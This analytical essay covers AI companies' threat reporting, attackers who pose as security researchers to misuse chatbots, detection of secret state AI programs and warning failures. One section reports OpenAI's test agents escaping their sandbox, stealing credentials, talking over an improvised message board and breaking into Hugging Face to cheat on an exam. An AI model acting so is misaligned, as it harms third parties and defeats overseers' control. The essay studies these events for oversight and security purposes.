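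The harm a report does depends on who receives it and what they do, though both sides tend to treat all reports alike. Suppose a company could report 2,000 more users a year, five of whom were planning an attack. Sending armed officers to all 2,000 homes would be hard to defend, but it might be reasonable to have a specialist check whether any of the users had recently bought a gun or threatened a neighbor. That check would also supply the independent evidence that the company's reviewers lack.

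Van Dort proposes that companies send serious threats to a national tipline and that outside experts decide which ones should go to the police. Similarly, banks' reports usually go to a financial intelligence agency rather than to the local police. The proposal would still expose private conversations to more strangers, and the child-safety figures suggest that the volume of reports could be overwhelming. But it is better than lowering the threshold for police referrals, because it makes each mistaken report less harmful.

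Geist's demand for figures is compatible with either approach, and OpenAI has begun to meet it. On October 30, 2026, it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. If ChatGPT has at least 200 million users, that is at most about one referral per million users, so the threshold is evidently still high. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests.

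OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused by the authorities of telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put his arrest around June 20, so the referral cannot be one of the 200.

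His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is reasonable whether or not he is guilty, because a sentence about killing someone means something different if the chatbot has just suggested a scene for a story.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It is also adding milder responses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly.

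The total number of referrals cannot show whether the threshold is right. To judge that, the public would need to know how many referrals the police considered serious, which would help measure false alarms, and how many later attackers had accounts that the company flagged but did not refer, which would help measure misses. Other companies publish less. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two conversations that Anthropic reported to the police within six weeks, and notes that Anthropic has published no threshold.

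### How Anthropic ranks hackers

A company can learn more about a hacker than about a would-be gunman, who only talks to the chatbot, because a hacker may have the model carry out part of the attack. For example, the model may write the malicious program or run commands on the victim's computers.

Anthropic ranks such users with its AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the actor wanted, and the actual or potential impact (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*).

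Guru and colleagues add the factors because multiplying them, as Singer's formula does, gives zero whenever one factor is zero. In one of their examples, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working program that could spread from computer to computer. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because he has no harmful intent, even though the model has just made something dangerous. In another example, a criminal has built working malware but, as far as anyone can tell, has not yet used it. Multiplication would again give zero, even though a warning would be most useful at that point.

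In an invented example, the beginner scores 0 out of 10 as an actor, 9 for the model's contribution and 9 for potential impact, while the criminal scores 9, 9 and 0. Multiplying the scores gives zero in both cases. Adding them gives 18, which keeps either from being overlooked but ranks them equally, although the beginner made a mistake and the criminal is preparing a crime. Guru and colleagues accept this kind of limitation and describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction that an attack will succeed. The score can help investigators decide which cases to read first, but they still have to judge intent themselves.

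Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Most of the users (560) had sought help developing malware. Only 54 had used Claude for "lateral movement", or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

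The users' technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of their score, with a correlation of only 0.28. The number of techniques they used was no better a guide. The Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk users had tried more than 30. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software around Claude that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

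The finding about lateral movement is partly circular, because the score gives that activity a high weight. A bigger limitation is that every account in the dataset belonged to someone Anthropic had already judged malicious. Professional security testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks, also write attack programs and carry out lateral movement. Without knowing how often they ask Claude for the same help, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. The FBI's studies of shooters also lack a comparison group of people who weren't attackers.

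### Attackers who look like professionals

State-sponsored hackers take advantage of the overlap between legitimate and malicious requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how APT31, a China-based group, told Google's Gemini model that it was a security researcher trying out a new tool, then had Gemini analyze ways of breaking into specific American targets. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to look up defense companies, their technical jobs and what those jobs paid, which a real recruiter would also look up.

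Requests sent by malware can look equally harmless. Google found a malicious program that sent Gemini a fixed request for computer code and then used the code to install more malware. Google concedes that the request was not malicious in itself and was unlikely to look malicious without the context.

Requests for help with language are even more ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that sounded more engaging and less obviously foreign. Millions of honest people ask for the same kind of help with their work.

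Investigators often identify these users from evidence outside the request. Google saw one group use Gemini to search for email addresses and account details, and shortly afterward send fraudulent messages to all of those accounts. The search was only weak evidence until the messages followed, which made it close to proof, but by then the attack had begun.

Attackers sometimes reveal themselves. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user also had it edit status reports on other covert operations. Editing is an innocuous task, but the reports gave OpenAI evidence of a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent, which is more than a suspicious question would have revealed.

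In another case, investigators had to look beyond the chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting a supposed community of experts in Israel. The investigators then found the community's website, which carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. They traced the accounts to Russia and banned them.

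Like collections of foiled plots, these reports leave out attackers nobody caught, such as any group that posed as a security researcher and never made a mistake.

AI companies can ask users to prove who they are. Anthropic uses a verification program for security professionals to handle some requests that could serve either attack or defense. Faking an identity convincingly is harder than lying in a chat window, so passing verification is better evidence of honesty than a user's word. But verification takes legitimate users time and effort, and a well-funded state may still pass.

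### What other companies can see

An attacker can spread his work across several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that hostile groups increasingly appeared to use more than one model. For example, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted before used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. Google reports that a China-based group used Gemini "and other AI tools" to collect information on people in Pakistan.

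An attacker who splits requests among companies can greatly weaken the evidence each company sees. Suppose an attacker asks three companies for one piece of help each, and an attacker is ten times as likely as any other user to make each request. If the prior odds that a user is an attacker are 1 to 10 million, each company would put the odds at 1 to a million and sensibly do nothing. Someone who saw all three requests, and knew that they came from the same person, would put the odds at 1 to 10,000. Those odds are still low, but they could justify having someone read the conversations.

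Companies share some findings. Anthropic says it regularly passes technical details and investigators' results to partners in industry and government. This works best for known hacking groups, whose computers and methods other investigators can recognize. It helps less with an unknown person who uses a different email address for each service. Sharing the private conversations of everyone who looks slightly suspicious would raise Geist's objections on a much larger scale.

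In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), the former head of the American cyber agency CISA proposes a council that meets weekly, where the leading AI companies and intelligence officials would compare incidents and near misses. This could reveal a pattern across companies, but it would do little to identify a single user.

Anyone can download open-weight models and run them privately. Companies cannot ban these users, and no exchange between companies covers them. Stricter monitoring of hosted services may help companies detect careless attackers but push the most careful ones toward open-weight models. The best hosted models are still more capable, so attackers who switch lose some capability, but an older or weaker model may be good enough for many attacks.

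### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the intruder entered through the system that processes datasets, stole credentials and spread through several internal networks over a weekend. Hugging Face concluded from the speed and number of the actions that AI agents were carrying them out. It treated the agents as the tools of an unknown attacker and reported the incident to the police. It could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards disabled or an open-weight one.

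Safeguards can also mistake defenders for attackers. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze records of the break-in with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own computers.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, not a human attacker, were responsible. It had been testing them, with some of their safeguards removed, on ExploitGym, an exam that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to have no access to the internet, but they reached it and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

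OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the exam's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Many agents already had the correct answer from cheating, but they continued to attack Hugging Face because they had read that the exam also checked how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version of the exam did not include that check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

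An outside investigator could hardly have guessed that the motive was to cheat on a test, because stolen passwords and secret communication are normally good evidence that someone means harm. The weekend timing apparently wasn't chosen to avoid staff, though it might have looked as if a human attacker had picked a time when few were working.

The scale of the effort was also misleading. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed. Doing this by hand would have implied a large team with a strong reason to get in. But persistence takes an AI agent very little effort, so it is much weaker evidence of intent than an expensive military build-up.

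OpenAI was slow to recognize that its own agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and testing resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, more than a week after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior.

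Hugging Face did not need to know the intruder's motive to close the flaws, replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected machines. Motive matters more when the victim is considering punishment or retaliation. If the agents had instead broken into a power company in another country, that country's government might have concluded that the United States was preparing an attack.

OpenAI had the best evidence of what had happened. Its records included the agents' written reasoning, and one agent had described the break-in as "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. Investigators of a human attack rarely get such direct evidence. But a victim can see these records only if the developer searches them and admits what it finds, as OpenAI did. A government might prefer to say nothing if its AI agents escaped from a secret test. It could also order a real attack and claim, more plausibly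 than before, that the agents had escaped from a test.

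## Would a state's secret AI crash program be noticed?

Governments have tried to detect each other's secret weapons programs since the 1940s. They have missed real programs and believed in others that did not exist. They usually had some evidence but misjudged how fast a program was moving, what a building or purchase was for, or whether the other government had decided to act.

### Secret weapons programs since 1945

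Soon after the Second World War, the United States knew that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb. Agents reported uranium mining in East Germany, and orders at a chemical plant there for very pure calcium, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal. On July 1, 1949, the CIA judged that mid-1950 was the earliest the Soviet Union might have a bomb and that mid-1953 was more probable. The Soviets tested their first bomb on August 29. The CIA repeated the 1953 estimate in a memorandum on September 20, although an American weather plane had already picked up radioactive debris from the explosion. Analysts had thought a uranium shortage would hold the program back, but the Soviets had more uranium than expected, and a spy, Klaus Fuchs, had given them the design of an American bomb.

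The Soviet biological weapons program stayed hidden much longer. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, and soon afterward set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and drugs. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected an accident, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. The West learned how big the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that it had employed about 30,000 people. A closed state can evidently keep a very large workforce quiet for 15 years, though a single defector may reveal activity that can't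 be seen in satellite pictures of laboratories.

India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, so its capability was not in doubt, but it was unclear whether it would test again. In late 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at the test site, the American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and no test followed. The Indians also learned what the satellites could see. Before the tests of May 1998, they worked mostly at night and put equipment back in its usual place by morning. The new governing party's election manifesto had said it would exercise the option to introduce nuclear weapons, but American officials did not expect it to go ahead. An inquiry led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah found that analysts had engaged in mirror-imaging, assuming that Indian leaders would think as Americans did.

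Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq hid a large uranium enrichment program from American intelligence. International inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha and reported nothing wrong, but after the war inspectors found that part of the secret program had been there. One of the program's enrichment methods used giant electromagnets. The United States had abandoned this method after the 1940s because it was so inefficient, and few Western analysts were looking for it.

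In October 2002, American agencies made the opposite mistake when they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They based the nuclear judgment partly on the strong aluminum tubes Iraq was buying, which most of the agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's specialists correctly thought the tubes were more likely for rockets. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of weapons and concluded that it had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

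The first error helped cause the second. Analysts who remembered how well Iraq had hidden its program took a lack of evidence as a sign of more hiding, when it should have made them less sure that a program existed.

### Counting the chips

AI programs also depend on specialized chips, which are scarce and which outsiders can try to count. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and researchers usually measure them in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that very few companies can make such chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all of the advanced ones, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could build a secret factory for the best chips today. A state with known factories of its own, such as China, could still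 mislead outsiders about how many chips those factories produce.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The missing chips are probably scattered among many small buyers, but the limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips could fill ten clusters of 100,000.

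Outsiders may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The data centers that Epoch AI has located hold only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large data centers. A government could also take over chips that outsiders had already counted as belonging to one of its companies and use them for a secret program.

Smuggling makes the count for China especially uncertain. Since 2022 the United States has required a license to export the most powerful chips and has denied it by default for shipments to China, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. That total is itself still unknown, according to ChinaTalk's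 *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

Counting chips would be easier if governments cooperated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has written a scenario called "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to limit AI and check on each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips by inspecting giant data centers and following manufacturers' customer records. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

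### Power, cooling and construction

Running 100,000 H100 chips takes about 130 megawatts (MW), according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. That is roughly what 100,000 American homes use. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and networking.

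Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and a large data center is recognizable from above by its cooling equipment. This equipment is less distinctive at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of several sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per chip.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centers at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled chiller plants or rows of cooling towers | 335 to 1,325 |
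| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on other buildings | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None that is noticeable, since the site fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out sites above about 10 MW, but this figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to hide.

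Construction may expose a secret data center before it starts running. Teague and colleagues considered data centers on the seabed, where the water would disperse most of the heat. They found that satellites would be most useful during construction and maintenance, partly because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. They think a state would more likely build underground or disguise the data center as another kind of industrial site.

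A large site also needs people nearby to keep it running. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day training run at Meta that used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 100,000 would have one every half hour.

A big program is hard to conceal because it has many parts, and a state that hides the cooling plant must still hide the power line, the deliveries and the technicians. A state could leave less evidence in any one place by splitting the program among many small sites, but then it would have to train one model over slow connections between them. Such training is becoming easier. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that made it 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry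 out a large training run. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and each site would draw only 6 or 7 MW.

### Researchers, publications and purchases

The people in a secret program are more likely than photographs to reveal its purpose. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that only thousands or tens of thousands of people do work relevant to the most advanced AI. An intelligence agency could try to monitor a group of that size and notice if several people in it left for an employer they would not name. But people also do this when they join a start-up that has not yet been publicly announced.

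It can also be a warning when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. His inference was reasonable because physicists had published freely until then and had no other obvious reason to stop. But AI companies keep their best methods from competitors, so an AI researcher who stops publishing today has most likely just joined one of these companies.

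Evidence from people may also become scarcer. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research within several years, and a program with fewer researchers has fewer people who might reveal it.

Purchases leave records, but buyers can falsify them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes chip smugglers who use foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. Mismatched trade statistics can reveal some of this smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

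Export controls give any Chinese company that wants banned chips a reason to hide its purchases, even if it only wants to run a shopping site. False labels and missing shipments would otherwise be strong evidence of a secret program. The controls may slow down a crash program, but they also weaken one of the signs outsiders could use to recognize it.

Leaders' statements help even less. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. As Bick and Potter concede about public statements in general, this reveals a broad aim but not a method, and a government that wanted to keep a program secret would not announce it.

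### What is a data center for?

Investigators who find a data center may still not know what it does. C4ADS points out that China needs advanced chips for commercial, medical and civilian purposes as well as military ones. The same chips serve all of these purposes.

Ownership gives some indication of what a data center is for. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by a private intelligence firm and a Washington research group, examined 856 organizations involved in building China's data centers and found that 88 had ties to the military, the defense industry or bodies under sanctions. The Washington Times (2025) describes one project, an underwater center off Hainan whose owners include several companies under American sanctions. The center supports DeepSeek-based assistants that can handle about 7,000 conversations a second. That use is commercial, and it might be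 the center's only one.

A military partner is only limited evidence that a data center houses a secret program. Suppose that one of 1,000 large data centers houses such a program, that this site is certain to have a military partner, and that a tenth of the ordinary sites have one too. About 100 ordinary sites would then have a military partner, so any given site with one would have only about a 1% chance of housing the program.

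A secret program would be hardest to notice if it needed no new buildings. If a government ordered a company to hand over a data center that had been serving chatbot users, the data center's power line and cooling plant would look the same the next day. Customers might find the service slower, and some employees would know about the handover.

Efficient methods also leave fewer traces. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group with that many chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to go beyond the best existing models eventually need far more chips to learn which ones work. A state that stole a finished model could skip much of this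 testing, just as Soviet physicists saved time by copying an American bomb.

Outside observation reveals little about purpose, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest combining it with evidence from inside. They describe technical checks on what chips are computing, but these require the other state's cooperation and mostly do not exist yet. Whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary spying are available now. How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Scher proposes encouraging whistleblowers with cash rewards and asylum for their families. The Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging precedent because few of its tens of thousands of employees defected.

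### CSET's watch list

In a 2022 CSET report, *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues began building a warning system for Chinese progress toward "general AI", by which they mean software that can handle unfamiliar situations on its own. They listed about 30 general signs to watch for, along with research topics and keywords in Chinese and English. The signs include secret programs, the disappearance of important researchers or lines of research, new buildings, larger budgets, suspicious purchases and "expressions of intent".

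A few of these would be strong evidence, but a secret program is what the watchers are trying to discover in the first place. Most of the others, including research on AI safety, would appear in any healthy AI industry. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that they had little to guide them, because experts do not agree on what general AI is and nobody has built it. They wanted the list to identify who in China was working on what, and did not expect it to measure progress.

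Hannas and colleagues report one success and one failure. Xiamen University had once housed a project to build an artificial brain, but a 2017 survey of such projects worldwide dropped the university from its inventory. When the researchers searched again in 2021, they found a revived AI institute, joint research with China's biggest technology companies and a series of papers on general AI. They did not find a major program, but they concluded that the university was probably returning to the field.

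Hannas and colleagues missed the growth of AI research in Wuhan. In 2020 one school at Wuhan University ranked second among all institutions in AI papers published in Chinese journals. A brain-mapping project in the city received a national grant of $10.2 million, while the average grant for brain-related AI research was less than $120,000. They saw the grant but left it out of their totals because it was so unusual. That is sensible when calculating an average, but warning analysts look for such cases. They also overlooked the opening of a large AI computing center in Wuhan in May 2021, although it was in the news.

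Nobody had hidden any of this. The Wuhan case suggests that even specialists who read Chinese and know the field can overlook a large, public effort in a place they are not watching.

### Was DeepSeek-R1 a warning failure?

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best model of that kind, and DeepSeek said it had cost far less to develop. On January 27, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

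Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers said DeepSeek had surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said at a conference, as The Washington Times reported, that before releasing its first reasoning model the company told officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up in five months. OpenAI had judged its lead correctly, but it had expected an American company to catch up first.

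Other people had been following DeepSeek. The Cipher Brief notes that Chinese media had been profiling the company since 2023 and describing its pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot in the fall of 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 that November, and a Hoover Institution paper (2024) called the model impressive and warned Americans against complacency. Defense One (2025) found that researchers already working on smaller, cheaper models were not surprised.

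It was a warning failure in the sense that the people who needed useful public information either did not see it or were not persuaded by it. It is harder to say whether intelligence agencies failed, because their reports on DeepSeek are secret. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times (2025) that the agencies had not historically monitored technological and economic targets well enough. His comment makes an intelligence failure more plausible, but he was speaking generally.

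The Cipher Brief's list of missed signs is less convincing. It includes DeepSeek's 1,950-square-meter office and the generous subsidies for computing power in its home city, Hangzhou. Many Chinese start-ups must have had offices, subsidies and flattering press coverage without producing anything like R1. The preview was much better evidence because outsiders could try the model.

Some of the alarm that followed was excessive. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* argues that the release fell short of "a true Sputnik moment", partly because DeepSeek still depended on American hardware. Outsiders could not agree on how DeepSeek had made the model. DeepSeek claimed to have used only H800s, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export controls. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen raised the possibility that this was a lie and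 described networks smuggling H100s on a large scale. If analysts cannot establish which chips a company used after it has published its methods and given away its model, they will know far less about a program that publishes nothing.

### The claim that China was racing to AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

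Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found that only a handful of passages in the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI, that all of them were in sections recommending that the United States race to build it, and that none supported Helberg's claim. The commission, which votes on recommendations in secret, later told The Washington Times that it had studied the Chinese Communist Party's actions and that its members had overwhelmingly agreed on the priority. The commission's chapter on technology, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes how Beijing has "aggressively" designed and funded programs to dominate future technologies, including AI, which is evidence of a general ambition that few people dispute.

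Obsolete also offers evidence that China was not racing. The 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which looks like an ordinary industrial target. The physicist Steve Hsu, who had recently talked with investors, researchers and officials in China, reported that nobody there was running a Manhattan Project and that the people he talked with expected to catch up later if AGI proved important. His report is weak evidence too, because people in a secret program would not have told him about it and most people outside it would not have known it existed.

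The commission could have found better evidence in Hannas and colleagues' report, which described state-backed institutes and large companies that openly said they were working toward general AI. Alibaba, for example, announced in 2021 that it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model. This was good evidence that Chinese laboratories were trying to build AGI. But there was no public evidence that the Chinese state was running a crash program to get it first, and without such a program, an American crash program would not be a matter of keeping up.

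Obsolete compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about how quickly his factories were producing missiles. New intelligence showed that the Soviets had just four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. The high estimates had largely reflected how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, but it had chosen to build very few.

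The comparison with the missile gap is a fair reason not to treat the ability to race as proof of a race. But the missile gap was easier to disprove, because American satellites could photograph the places where missiles would have to be, and a missile site has only one use. A photograph of a data center would not show whether it was being used to build AGI. A Chinese analyst could also take the commission's recommendation as a first sign of an American crash program.

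### Sabotage on the strength of a warning

Some strategists want governments to respond to such warnings with force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), its rivals would respond with "preventive sabotage". They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the sabotage could be a cyberattack on data centers or a physical strike on them and their power supply. If every state expects this response, none should try to race ahead.

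The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but MAIM needs much better warning. A state retaliates for a nuclear attack after it has happened, when there is little doubt about it. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage its rival's project before the project succeeds, based on an estimate of how close it is to success and what the rival intends.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether the United States and China could make such estimates reliably. In one example, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Seeing large data centers, new power lines and hiring would not correct this mistake, because the cloud service would explain them too. Analysts could also miss a real bid for superintelligence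 that depended on a better algorithm. Spying on a rival's progress to get better warning could itself cause a crisis, because it looks much the same as stealing the rival's methods.

Others doubt that states could agree on when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

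Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. Under the original proposal, states must also learn to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that merely runs consumer services. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about how states would behave, better warning is valuable whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. But their argument explains why states would want to identify dangerous projects and does little to show that they could.

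The risk of a false alarm would also grow over time. If each of two states had a 2% chance per year of mistaking a commercial expansion for a bid for dominance, the chance of at least one such mistake within ten years would be about 33%. Fear of sabotage makes this worse. AI Frontiers describes how a state that expects an attack on its data centers has a reason to strike first, and its rival, knowing this, has the same reason. Both would then be tempted to act on weaker evidence.

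Under the alert rule, a state needs strong evidence before it sabotages another state's program, because a mistake could start a war. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of a nuclear program that had ended 12 years earlier. Less drastic responses can start from much weaker evidence. In 1995 an ambassador used satellite photographs to persuade India to put off a nuclear test, though India also learned from them what to hide. Inspection is another possibility if states have agreed to it beforehand. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may not refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one.

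## Why do sound warnings fail to produce action?

Leaders can have a warning and a way to respond, and still respond late or not at all. For example, governments have never used their right to demand a chemical weapons inspection, even though they have often suspected each other of cheating.

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks surprise attacks succeed mainly because political leaders disbelieve warnings, rather than because intelligence services fail to give them. He drew this conclusion in *Surprise Attack* (1982) after studying attacks of the mid-twentieth century. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941, but he believed he could prevent it by not taking defensive measures that might look provocative. Meneses Ciuffardi notes in a review of the book that surprise was never total. The French in 1940 were unsure how Germany would attack,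 the Soviets in 1941 were unsure when, and the Americans that year were unsure where.

Leaders can also believe a warning too late. If they order a mobilization but the troops have no time to reach their positions, the attacker still benefits from surprise.

### Why leaders disbelieve, and what the cures cost

A leader who dismisses every warning of war will nearly always be right. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) retells a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and heard predictions of war year after year. "I denied it each time," he supposedly said. "I was only wrong twice." If he heard one prediction a year, he was right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

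A false alarm can also reduce the influence of the person who believed it. In May 1973 Israel's army chief, David Elazar, took the danger of an Egyptian attack more seriously than the intelligence officers did, and no attack came. The scholar Michael Handel told Betts that Elazar later complained he could no longer argue effectively against them, and so could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. This is one man's recollection, reported secondhand, but it suggests how the false alarm in May could have mattered in October even though Elazar himself still took warnings seriously.

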